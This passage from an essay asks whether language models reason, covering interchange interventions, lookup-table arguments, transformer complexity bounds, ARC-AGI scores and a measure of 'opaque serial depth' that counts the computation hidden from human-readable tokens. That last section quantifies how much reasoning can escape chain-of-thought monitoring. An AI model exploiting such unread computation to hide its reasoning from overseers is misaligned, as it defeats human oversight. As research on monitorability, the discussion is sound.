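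If beliefs don't have to be stored in the weights, in-context correction plausibly passes. One sentence can change a model's answer at once, whereas extinguishing an association takes many exposures. Associations from training also can't explain how the models in Detkov and colleagues' experiment combined facts about invented names. However, a model might also abandon a correct answer merely because the user objects. To show that it responds to reasons, a researcher would have to find that good reasons change its answer more than bad ones of similar length and wording.

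The same applies to a chain of thought. Suppose a model writes "Baltimore is in Maryland" and then withdraws its claim about Texas. The model has corrected itself without any change to its weights, so the argument about belief would exclude this case too. If a user's correction can be a rational intervention, so can a written step, provided that the later text depends on what the step says.

The evidence for pure association is also weaker than it looks. Training adjusts whatever weights produced an output, so enough contrary examples could break either an associative transition or one that followed a formal rule. Gottlieb and colleagues make a similar complaint about electrodes. Their conclusion therefore depends on excluding chatting, and their fallback position is only that chatting "does not improve our evidential situation".

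### Logical invariance

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, starts from definitions of reasoning as logical and systematic thinking, and argues that language models don't fit them. The argument describes a model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current state of a system and returns a probability for each possible next outcome. Anything that happened earlier matters only if it has left a trace in the current state. For a language model, the state is the text in its context window, which holds at most *L* tokens:

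*κ*θ(· | *x*) = *p*θ(*x*ₜ | *x*ₜ₋L, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

Here *x* stands for the text so far, *θ* for the weights, and the dot for all possible next tokens. This is the forward pass in different notation.

Højer proposes two measures of how logically such a kernel behaves. Transformation invariance means that the predictions hardly change when someone alters the text without altering its logic. Let *T* be a set of such alterations, for instance changes in the order of the premises. Then for every *t* in *T*:

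TV(*κ*θ(· | *x*), *κ*θ(· | *t*(*x*))) ≤ *ε*T

TV is the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of tokens. Inferential invariance concerns a rule *r*, such as modus ponens. For every pair of a text *x* and a conclusion *y* that the rule draws from it:

*κ*θ(*y* | *x*) ≥ 1 − *δ*r

This must also hold after the alterations in *T*. A perfectly logical model would have *ε*T and *δ*r equal to zero.

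Suppose a model is given the premises about sparrows and asked whether all sparrows are mortal. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. With the premises in another order, it gives "yes" 0.7 and "no" 0.3. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.2, so *ε*T is at least 0.2. The lower probability of the correct conclusion, "yes", is 0.7, so *δ*r is at least 0.3.

A model that always answers "yes" has an *ε*T of zero, so transformation invariance means little unless someone also checks the answers. *δ*r makes sense only when the question allows only one answer, because two different conclusions that follow from the same text can't both have a probability above one half. Within those limits the measures are useful, and benchmarks that reword their questions estimate something similar.

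The Markov description can't show that a system doesn't reason, because it also fits systems that plainly follow logical rules. A theorem prover, for example, is a program that derives each line of a proof from earlier lines by explicit rules. If its state is defined as everything in the computer's finite memory, including the program and its current position, then the next state depends only on the present one, with a probability of one for a single successor and zero for all others. The prover is therefore a Markov process too. The description also fits a lookup table, because it specifies what the next output depends on but not how the system produces that output.

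Højer has another argument that doesn't depend on the Markov description. A prover's rules guarantee that its conclusions follow, but language models learn to predict text, and nothing in that training guarantees logical consistency. Any consistency they show reflects regularities in the data. But the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the network contains no rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum hold that a system can contain a rule and still make frequent errors. A regularity in the data can also be a procedure, such as the column addition that Nye and colleagues' models learned from examples.

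Højer recommends replacing "reasoning" with "inference", in the statistical sense of generalising from data. That choice is unfortunate because philosophers use "inference" for much of what Højer denies to language models.

Logical invariance doesn't require intermediate computation, since a table could store the right probabilities for every wording. Intermediate computation doesn't guarantee invariance either, since a system might work through each step of a problem and still go wrong when someone adds an irrelevant detail.

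### Skill on unfamiliar tasks

The computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Although this isn't a definition of reasoning, people often cite results on Chollet's ARC tests as evidence that a model reasons, because remembered answers don't help with a new task. In the early versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, according to the technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the harder ARC-AGI-2, the organisers kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

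ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions. The player must find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, launched it in March 2026 and reported scores of 100 percent for humans and 0.26 percent for leading AI models (ARC Prize, 2026). The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* page.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
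|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Scores on the older tests also rose quickly. ARC Prize reported in December 2025 that the best commercial model scored 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Less than a year later, GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 percent.

*Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, from the news site The Decoder, reports that the July score for GPT-5.6 belongs to its Sol version. The jump from 7.8 percent to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9 percent is real progress, but part of it may come from the test conditions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7 percent in the standard set-up, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent in a set-up that also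 preserves, between requests, OpenAI's own record of the model's reasoning, which the testers can't read. If GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the standard set-up, its 7.8 percent should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent.

Astra also learned the games quickly, using fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels in the set-up with the preserved record. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could solve the games. The organisation doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules.

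Efficient learning in a game of this kind requires something like intermediate computation, at least across moves. The player discovers what a control does and uses that to choose later moves, so a different discovery would lead to different moves. Astra's notes show some of these intermediate results, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms in order. A table that already listed the right move for every situation could match the score without having acquired a skill. It is less clear that a single grid puzzle requires intermediate computation, because a network might solve it in one pass by recognising a familiar kind of transformation.

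Intermediate computation doesn't require any skill at new tasks. An adding machine, for example, carries digits correctly but can't learn to do anything else.

Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", in the set-up that preserves its record. That setting normally controls how much a model writes to itself before it replies. Astra still played through many moves, and at each one it could use all its layers and draw on earlier moves and observations. The score therefore does not show that Astra succeeded without reasoning, or how much of the work took place in hidden states and how much in text.

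## Stating the definition precisely: dependence, intermediate states and "nontrivial"

To find out whether an output, such as one of Astra's moves, depended on intermediate computation, a researcher has to name the intermediate result and predict what would happen if it were different. Suppose *X* is the question, *M* is the intermediate result and *Y* is the answer. The researcher's hypothesis is that the system first works out *M* from the question, *m* = *f*(*x*), and then works out the answer from *M* and the rest of the question, *y* = *g*(*m*, *x*).

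### Dependence as a predicted change

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) tested models on questions of this form, including some about the capital of the country where a landmark stands. For Taq-i Kisra, an ancient ruin, the country is Iraq and the answer is Baghdad. For Mount Rainier National Park, the country is the United States and the answer is Washington, D.C.

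Suppose a researcher runs a model on the Taq-i Kisra question. Partway through the layers, the researcher replaces the part of the hidden state that seems to carry the country with the same part from the Mount Rainier question. The prompt still names Taq-i Kisra. If the model gets its answer from the country, it should now answer "Washington, D.C." In general, for any two questions *x* and *x*′:

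answer to *x*, with *M* taken from *x*′ = *g*(*f*(*x*′), *x*)

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) calls this swap an interchange intervention. A researcher can run the same test on a chain of thought by changing "Iraq" to "the United States" and letting the model continue.

It matters that the answer changes to the predicted one. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, ran a weaker test on Coconut and a similar method called CODI, both of which replace written steps with vectors. They set one vector at a time to zero and counted how many answers changed. On school maths problems, several models changed 10 to 20 percent or more of their answers. On commonsense questions, mostly fewer than 10 percent changed. So some answers did depend on the vectors, but the test doesn't show what the vectors stood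 for. A vector of zeros may also be unlike anything the network normally produces, so the answer could change because the network has stopped working properly.

An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the network might represent the country in two places and the experiment might have altered only one.

The definition also needs to specify a range of questions. A single successful swap could be luck, for instance if the model tends to output "Washington, D.C." whenever an intervention disturbs its computation. A model that computes the country for questions about landmarks may also compute no similar intermediate step for questions about films.

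### Causal abstraction

Most procedures have more than one intermediate result, and causal abstraction extends the same test to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task from research on animal and infant cognition. A subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then checks whether the two comparisons gave the same result.

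A network implements this algorithm if interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm. In symbols:

*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*ω₍ᵢ₎)

*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is an intervention on the network. The function *ω* maps *i* to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and *τ* translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables. Running the network under *i* and translating the result with *τ* must give the same values as running the algorithm under the matching intervention.

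Geiger and colleagues give a small network for which this works. It takes four inputs, here 0 or 1. Its first two hidden values are max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁). Both are 0 if the first two inputs are equal, and otherwise one of them is 1, so (0, 0) stands for "same" and (1, 0) or (0, 1) for "different". For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no. If a researcher changes the first two hidden values from (1, 0) to (0, 0), the answer becomes yes, as the algorithm predicts.

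Trained networks are rarely this tidy. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network on the same task but couldn't match any group of its hidden values to the two comparisons. They found a match only after rotating the hidden state, which mixes its numbers without losing information.

Rotation is a mild form of translation. Stronger forms can make a circuit equivalent to an algorithm it doesn't seem to follow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that records whether the first pair matches but never uses the result. It computes the final answer in one step from all four inputs and copies it to the output. Under a suitable translation, this circuit is still equivalent to the two-step algorithm, even under interventions. But to "set" the first comparison, the researcher has to replace the rule that produces the final answer, which is a much bigger change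 than overwriting a value. It seems wrong to say that this circuit's answer depended on the first comparison.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Under a few fairly weak assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task if there is no limit on the translation. One assumption is that the hidden states lose no information about the input. A flexible enough translation can then recover the whole input from a hidden state, compute *M* itself, and write back a state that leads to the required answer. In that case, the translation does the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

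They showed that this also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a flexible translation, interchange interventions gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time in language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. When the translation could only rotate or reflect the hidden state, the interventions came close to that rate only in a fully trained model.

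Anyone who claims that a network implements a procedure should therefore state in advance which translations they allow, and report what the same search finds in an untrained copy of the network. The usual choice is a linear translation, such as a rotation, but small recurrent networks can store sequences in a form that no linear translation recovers. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

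### Recalling a fact also passes the test

A more basic difficulty is that, even under the strictest translation, recalling a single fact can meet the causal condition. Suppose a researcher asks a model for the capital of France. A hidden state in the lower layers encodes that the question is about France, and another in the upper layers encodes "Paris". If the researcher replaces either one with the corresponding state from a question about Japan, the model should answer "Tokyo", so both states meet the condition.

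The triviality objection is that every layered network has intermediate states and its answers depend on them, so this dependence alone can't distinguish computing an answer from recalling it. The word "nontrivial" has to exclude the dependence found in every layered network, and it can be defined in at least three ways.

The simplest way to define "nontrivial" is to require that *M* be neither a copy of the question nor an answer already decided. The state for "France" fails because it restates the question, and the state for "Paris" fails because nothing remains to be worked out. The country in the landmark question passes because many landmarks lead to Iraq, and Iraq leads to different answers depending on whether the question asks for the capital or the currency.

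This depends on the range of questions. For example, one of Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks was to add 10 to a number and double the result, so that 699 leads to 709 and then to 1,418. Each question in this task has a different value of *M*, and each value of *M* has a different answer, so someone who looked only at this task could describe 709 as the question or the answer in another form. These descriptions fail once the range includes questions that start by adding 20 or end by tripling, because 689 then also leads to 709, and 709 can lead to 2,127.

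Second, *M* must solve a subproblem that comes up in many questions. To test this, a researcher can take the state for "Iraq" from a question about capitals and insert it as the model processes a question about currencies. If the model then answers "dinar", it can use the intermediate result for more than one purpose. This rules out a state that the model learned only as part of one memorized question.

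But reuse doesn't guarantee that *M* took much computation. For example, a hidden state might encode only that the answer should be a city. That state would be useful in thousands of questions, and it is neither the question nor the answer, but even a network that recalled every capital from a memorized list could have it.

To address this, the third requirement depends on what the system would need without *M*. *M* contributed little if the system could reach the same answers with about the same resources, and substantially if it would need far more storage or many more layers.

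### Adding twenty numbers

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, Levesque (2009) worked out what this would require for addition. He imagined a person who can't add sitting in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum.

In Book A, the person looks up the first number as a chapter, the second as a section, the third as a subsection, and so on. The twentieth number leads to an entry, which they copy out. Nobody would say that this person is adding. But each number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so the book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even with Levesque's figure of about 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, which is higher than the usual estimates, each atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ entries.

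A smaller table doesn't help. Levesque puts the limit of what people could build at 10²⁰ answers, and a table of that size would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing the sum of a randomly chosen list.

Running sums avoid the table. The person adds the first two numbers, adds the third to the result, and continues until they have done nineteen additions. The running sum after ten numbers is a good example of a nontrivial *M*:

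- It isn't a copy of the input. Ten numbers can take 10¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, but their sum has only about 10¹¹ possible values. On average, 10⁸⁹ different lists lead to the same *M*.
- It isn't the answer, because ten numbers are still to come.
- The effect of changing it is easy to predict. If someone secretly adds 7 to the running sum, the final answer should be 7 too high.

Levesque's alternative, Book B, works column by column and never computes these running sums. It contains a 100-entry table for adding two single digits and short instructions for carrying. A person following the instructions consults the table 600 times. A third method would add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until one sum remains after five rounds.

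All three methods give the same sums but different intermediate results. The size of Book A therefore shows that anyone who reliably gets these sums right must compute something along the way, but not what they compute. To find out whether a particular system uses running sums, columns or pairs, a researcher has to intervene on it.

Every one of these methods also involves lookup. Levesque's example is Book C, which lists the sum of every possible pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries in all, and gives instructions for combining them. He counts this method as addition, in effect with ten-digit numbers as the digits. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person would look up the answer in one step instead of computing it, and Levesque would not say that they knew how to add.

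The argument works because the lists can be any of the 10²⁰⁰ possibilities. A table of only a thousand rows would be enough to answer a published test of a thousand addition problems, so a perfect score would be much weaker evidence.

### A thousand entities and twenty relations

For stored facts, the savings are smaller. Suppose a model must answer questions about 1,000 entities and 20 relations, such as "mother of" or "birthplace of", and each relation maps each entity to exactly one other. If the model stores every answer separately, the number of entries grows by a factor of 20 with each additional hop.

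| Type of question | Calculation | Answers to store |
|---|---|---|
| One hop | 1,000 × 20 | 20,000 |
| Two hops | 1,000 × 20² | 400,000 |
| Three hops | 1,000 × 20³ | 8,000,000 |

A model that composes facts needs only the first 20,000 entries, while storing everything takes 8,420,000, or 421 times as many. But composing uses more of the network's layers.

Unlike Book A, the full table of facts could easily exist. Identifying one of 1,000 entities takes about ten bits, so all the answers would fit into roughly 84 million bits. A model with seven billion weights of 16 bits each can store more than a thousand times as much. With a million entities and a thousand relations, two-hop questions alone would have 10¹² answers, and the table would no longer fit in the model. The model could still store the combinations that appear often in its training text and fail on the rest.

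So we can't assume that a model composes facts just because composing is more efficient. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate result inside the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, using only questions that it answered correctly. When the model had to give the Spanish for the opposite of a word, they could usually detect the English opposite. Given "bogus", for example, the model represented "authentic" before producing "auténtico". When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found almost no sign of the director. Both tasks have the form *g*(*f*(*x*)), but the model seems to have computed *f*(*x*) in the first and gone directly from *x* to the answer in the second.

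The method could have missed a director represented in an unusual way, although follow-up interventions supported the same conclusion. The storage argument therefore gives a reason to expect computation for two-hop facts in general, but individual cases still need to be checked.

### Block's conversation machine

The lookup table became well known in philosophy through a thought experiment in Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) about a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test without thinking. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

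Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which one party's replies all make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation from the list that begins with it and prints the next line. After each later sentence, it picks a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line of that. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on whether that behaviour is sensible.

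The machine has intermediate states. In one version, the conversations form a tree, and the machine moves down a branch with every line. But each point on the tree represents the exact conversation so far, so the state is a copy of the input. The machine therefore fails the first requirement for a nontrivial *M*, however large its table is.

Block himself considers the obvious objection that nobody could build it. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, the list would have (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

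Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long a memorizing machine could keep up a conversation. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries about five bits of information, which gives nearly 17 bits per second. He also assumed that the machine could store one bit in the smallest volume that physicists consider meaningful, far more than any real device could. A machine the size of the universe could then store replies for about 37 seconds of conversation. Making the universe ten times larger adds 0.6 seconds, because each extra second multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. The limit falls to about 27 seconds if signals also have to cross the machine in time for it to reply. With realistic storage, a machine one mile in radius would last less than six seconds.

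Block answers that physical impossibility doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence fails if it gets even one conceivable case wrong. He adds that anyone who amends the definition to require that the system avoid an explosive search has accepted his conclusion, since this is a condition on what happens inside the system.

I think both sides are right about different questions. Block's machine shows that correct behaviour and intermediate computation are different things, so one can't define the other. Shieber's calculation shows that, in our universe, sufficiently long and varied behaviour is very good evidence that a system isn't just looking up whole replies. Someone who defines reasoning by intermediate computation can accept both results, because their definition is about what happens inside the system.

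McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that the table need not be as mindless as it looks. If scientists had a program that accurately modelled a human mind, an automatic procedure could work out the program's reply to every possible conversation and store the results in a table. The table would be an optimized version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the program with mental states should credit the table with them too.

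Whether or not that argument holds for intelligence, the definition here counts only computation that happens after the question is asked. The table's replies took a great deal of computation to produce, but all of it happened before the judge asked anything. Similarly, training may have involved a long computation to store the answer "Lula" in a language model's weights, but that computation doesn't count as reasoning about the question someone asks today.

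### Limits on size and time

A formal definition can exclude lookup tables by limiting size. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) does this when it defines the depth of a neural network. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and the network's depth is the smallest depth among circuits of simple operations that produce the same outputs. The paper counts only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of weights, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. Without this limit, a giant table would make the measure misleading, because a circuit can reproduce any function of *n* inputs at a depth of about *n* if its size can grow exponentially.

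This works for comparing families of networks as they get larger, but it excludes nothing for a single network, since any finite table is smaller than some polynomial. Block noticed a similar problem with definitions that require a system to avoid explosive search. A lookup machine might qualify if the system only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, and people might not qualify if it must never face one. For a single model, a better limit on table size is a fixed number, and the natural choice is the model's actual storage. No model could store a table for Levesque's twenty numbers, but most could store one for the 8,420,000 facts.

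Time matters as well as size. In 1988 the physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth, which combines the two. In a simplified form, the logical depth of a string of symbols is the shortest time in which a program can produce it, counting only programs that are at most *s* bits longer than the shortest one:

depth*ₛ*(*x*) = min { time(*p*) : *p* outputs *x*, and length(*p*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *s* }

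*K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. A string is deep if a short program can produce it only by running for a long time, and producing it faster requires a much longer program. A million zeros have little depth because a short program prints them quickly. A million random digits also have little depth, because their shortest program more or less contains the digits and only has to print them.

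Logical depth captures the tradeoff between storing and computing, but it doesn't test whether a model reasoned. It describes the output, not the process, so a machine can copy a deep string from memory without repeating the computation that produced it. A short answer such as "Lula" is never deep, because a program can contain it, so the measure makes sense only for a large collection of answers. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program. Finally, the measure is stricter than necessary. Addition isn't deep, because a short program does it quickly, yet nobody could replace it with a table in Levesque's case.

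### The definition in its strongest form

Put together, these conditions give the following definition. An answer depended on nontrivial intermediate computation if there is an intermediate result *M*, produced between the question and the answer, such that over a stated range of questions:

1. Replacing *M* with another value, and leaving the question alone, changes the answer to the one that the procedure predicts. The researcher chooses the translation between hidden states and *M* in advance, and the same method fails on an untrained network.
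2. Different questions lead to the same *M*, and the same *M* leads to different answers, depending on what else the question asks.
3. Without intermediate results of this kind, a system would need more storage or more layers than the model has to answer the same questions equally well.

The first two conditions can be tested on a particular answer. The third concerns the whole range, and many ordinary cases won't meet it. If a model finds Stevie Wonder's mother by first identifying Stevie Wonder, it meets the first two, but it could have stored the answer using very little of its capacity. It would be odd to deny that the model worked out the answer just because it had room to memorize it. The third condition is most useful when researchers can't look inside a model, because it lets them infer some intermediate computation from behaviour alone.

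The researcher still has to choose the range of questions and decide how often the predictions may fail. The range affects the result most, as the example of 709 showed, and a narrow range makes almost any intermediate result look trivial. As for failed predictions, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows an algorithm except on one input, where it gets the wrong answer. Strictly speaking, the network implements a different algorithm with the exception built in. Most people would prefer to say that it follows the simpler algorithm and sometimes makes a mistake, but the mathematics doesn't determine how many mistakes are too many.

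The definition also leaves open what *M* has to represent. Block describes a second machine, which predicts a person's typed replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. It has no table of replies, and its output depends on an enormous amount of intermediate computation. Block still denies that it is intelligent, because it calculates particle paths rather than thinking about the conversation. Anyone who agrees can also require *M* to represent something relevant to the question, such as the country a landmark is in.

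## Measuring how much serial computation a model can do before it answers

Before looking for an intermediate result inside a network, a researcher can check whether the network could perform enough consecutive steps to compute it. This limit is the network's serial depth, the length of the longest sequence of operations in which each needs the result of the previous one. A network can do billions of operations in parallel and still have little serial depth. If a model gives a correct answer without writing any steps, and every known method for computing that answer takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass allows, the model probably got the answer some other way.

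### Circuit depth and the limit on one forward pass

Complexity theorists measure serial depth with circuits, which are diagrams of simple operations, called gates, connected by wires that never form a loop. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers two at a time takes seven additions but a depth of only three, because four of the additions can happen at once, then two, then one.

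Circuits are a suitable model for transformers because each layer works on all positions at the same time. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) study what a fixed number of these parallel layers can do as the input length grows without limit.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved that one forward pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Enough processors working in parallel could solve these problems in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input. Formally, they are the problems solved by circuits of constant depth whose number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. The proof assumes that each number inside the network has a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which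 is enough to point to any position in the text but not to pack a long text into one vector.

Some problems that people solve step by step are in TC⁰, so they aren't inherently serial. A person in Levesque's room adds twenty numbers by keeping a running total, but threshold circuits can add any quantity of numbers in constant depth.

A better candidate is the task of tracking five cups through a long list of shuffles, each rearranging all five, and saying where every cup ends up. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this task, known in mathematics as composing permutations, as its main example. A 1986 theorem places it among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class whose circuits may grow deeper in proportion to the logarithm of the input size. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups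 through lists of every length in one pass. The proof works only with five or more cups.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes the separation of the two classes as widely believed but still unproven. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that, as of June, nobody had proved strong limits on what even depth-three threshold circuits can compute. An argument that a model could not have solved a problem in one pass therefore usually rests on a conjecture.

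Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit also applies only to sufficiently long inputs. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one, so a network could combine the list in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one shuffle remains. A list of 1,000 shuffles takes ten rounds, and doubling the list adds one more. If each layer did one round, 60 layers would be enough for 2⁶⁰ shuffles, far more than anyone could type. "Inherently serial" here means that the required depth grows with the input's length, though possibly very slowly.

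In practice, networks fail much sooner. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the shuffling problem. Without written steps, the models' accuracy mostly stayed near 20 percent, the same as guessing among five positions.

### What written tokens add

The same small transformers solved the problem when they wrote out the arrangement after each shuffle. At each step, a model has to apply only one shuffle to the arrangement it has just written.

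Written steps could also have helped by giving the models more information during training. To check this, Li and colleagues trained other models to predict the same partial results while reading the list, but without writing them down and reading them back. Those models did much worse, which suggests that the written steps helped because the models could use each result as a new input.

Li and colleagues proved a formal version of this. If a circuit with *T* gates can solve a problem, a transformer of constant depth can solve it by writing about *T* tokens, provided *T* grows no faster than a power of the input length. In the proof, each token records the output of one gate. To produce the next token, attention retrieves the two values that the next gate needs, and the rest of the layer combines them. The construction uses fixed-precision numbers and vectors that get slightly longer as the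 input grows. It also allows a different network for each input length.

Without written steps, transformers with fixed precision are confined to AC⁰, a class weaker than TC⁰ because its gates can't count. AC⁰ circuits provably can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, so the advantage of writing steps doesn't depend on any conjecture for these transformers.

A very short chain adds nothing to this class. If the input has 1,000 tokens and the model writes ten tokens, each either 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit could try all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written.

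Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compared written tokens with the steps of a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer. Let CoT(*t*) be the problems that transformers can solve by writing *t* tokens, and TIME(*t*) the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps. For an input of length *n*, and ignoring logarithmic factors:

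TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²)

The left side means *t* written tokens are enough to imitate *t* steps of the machine. The right side limits how much more those tokens could achieve. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the input length, transformers can solve every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory and one reading of the input, including the cups problem. If the number can grow as any power of the input length, they can solve exactly the problems in P, the class computer scientists usually regard as tractable.

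The left side requires an idealised transformer whose precision grows logarithmically and whose attention averages evenly over the positions it selects. Each position attends only to earlier ones, and the normalisation is slightly more general than usual. The right side holds with or without the special attention and normalisation.

More writing continues to help beyond that point. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that for any reasonable function *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any *ε* above zero:

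CoT(*r*(*n*)) ⊊ CoT(*r*(*n*)¹⁺ᵋ)

For example, some problems can be solved with about *n*¹·⁰¹ written tokens but not with *n*. The proof builds on a classical theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so it doesn't rely on any unproved assumption about complexity classes.

All these results concern what a transformer could do with the right weights. Training might never find those weights.

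### Opaque serial depth

A classification like TC⁰ treats every fixed depth alike, whether the network has six layers or six hundred. For a particular model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a number. It starts from the depth of a network that computes a function *f*:

Depth(*f*) = min over circuits *C* of (max over paths *P* in *C* of length(*P*))

This is the longest path in the shallowest circuit that computes *f*, subject to the size limit that excludes lookup tables. A gate may either combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one number.

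To get the opaque serial depth, a researcher marks the points in the computation that people can read, such as the input and every written token. For each readable point *u*, let *f*ᵤ be the function that computes it from the readable points before it. Then:

opaque serial depth = max over *u* of Depth(*f*ᵤ)

In an ordinary chain of thought, every path stops at the next token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens therefore has about the same opaque serial depth as a model that writes one, although its total serial depth is far greater.

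No one can search all possible circuits, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound from the operations the network actually performs. They follow every path from each readable point to the next and add up the depth along it. An operation on one or two numbers adds 1 to the depth. A sum of *k* numbers adds log₂ *k*, rounded up, because the numbers can be added in pairs.

They illustrate the procedure with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four values each, and one output:

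- **First hidden layer:** one multiplication and one application of the function max(0, *x*), for a depth of 2.
- **Second hidden layer:** one multiplication, two rounds to add four numbers, and max(0, *x*) again, for a depth of 4.
- **Output:** one multiplication and two rounds of addition, for a depth of 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives bounds of 4,490 for the version with one billion weights, 6,206 for four billion, 8,754 for twelve billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds eight steps to it.

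These figures are hand calculations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that runs in seconds but gives figures about 28 percent higher for the same models, because it misses some ways of merging operations. Small differences between designs therefore mean little, and even large ones should be interpreted cautiously. The program gave 11,268 for the twelve-billion-weight Gemma 3 and 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts test model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower. But Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, ran the program on Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights and 13,750 for the 31-billion-weight version.

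The differences between basic architectures are much larger. In the table, *L* is the number of layers, *T* the number of tokens, *D* the length of the hidden state and *K* the number of hidden steps.

| Design | How unread information can travel | The bound grows in proportion to |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up the layers of one forward pass | *L*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent network | Up the layers and from token to token | (*L* + *T*) log *D* |
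| Continuous chain of thought, such as Coconut | Through all the layers again at every hidden step | *LK*(log *T* + log *D*) |
| Memory that stores hidden states between requests | Through any number of earlier requests | No limit in these terms |

If the smallest Gemma 3 took 1,000 hidden steps, as Coconut does, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A looped transformer falls between these two figures, because running all its layers four times roughly quadruples its depth.

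### Which points count as readable

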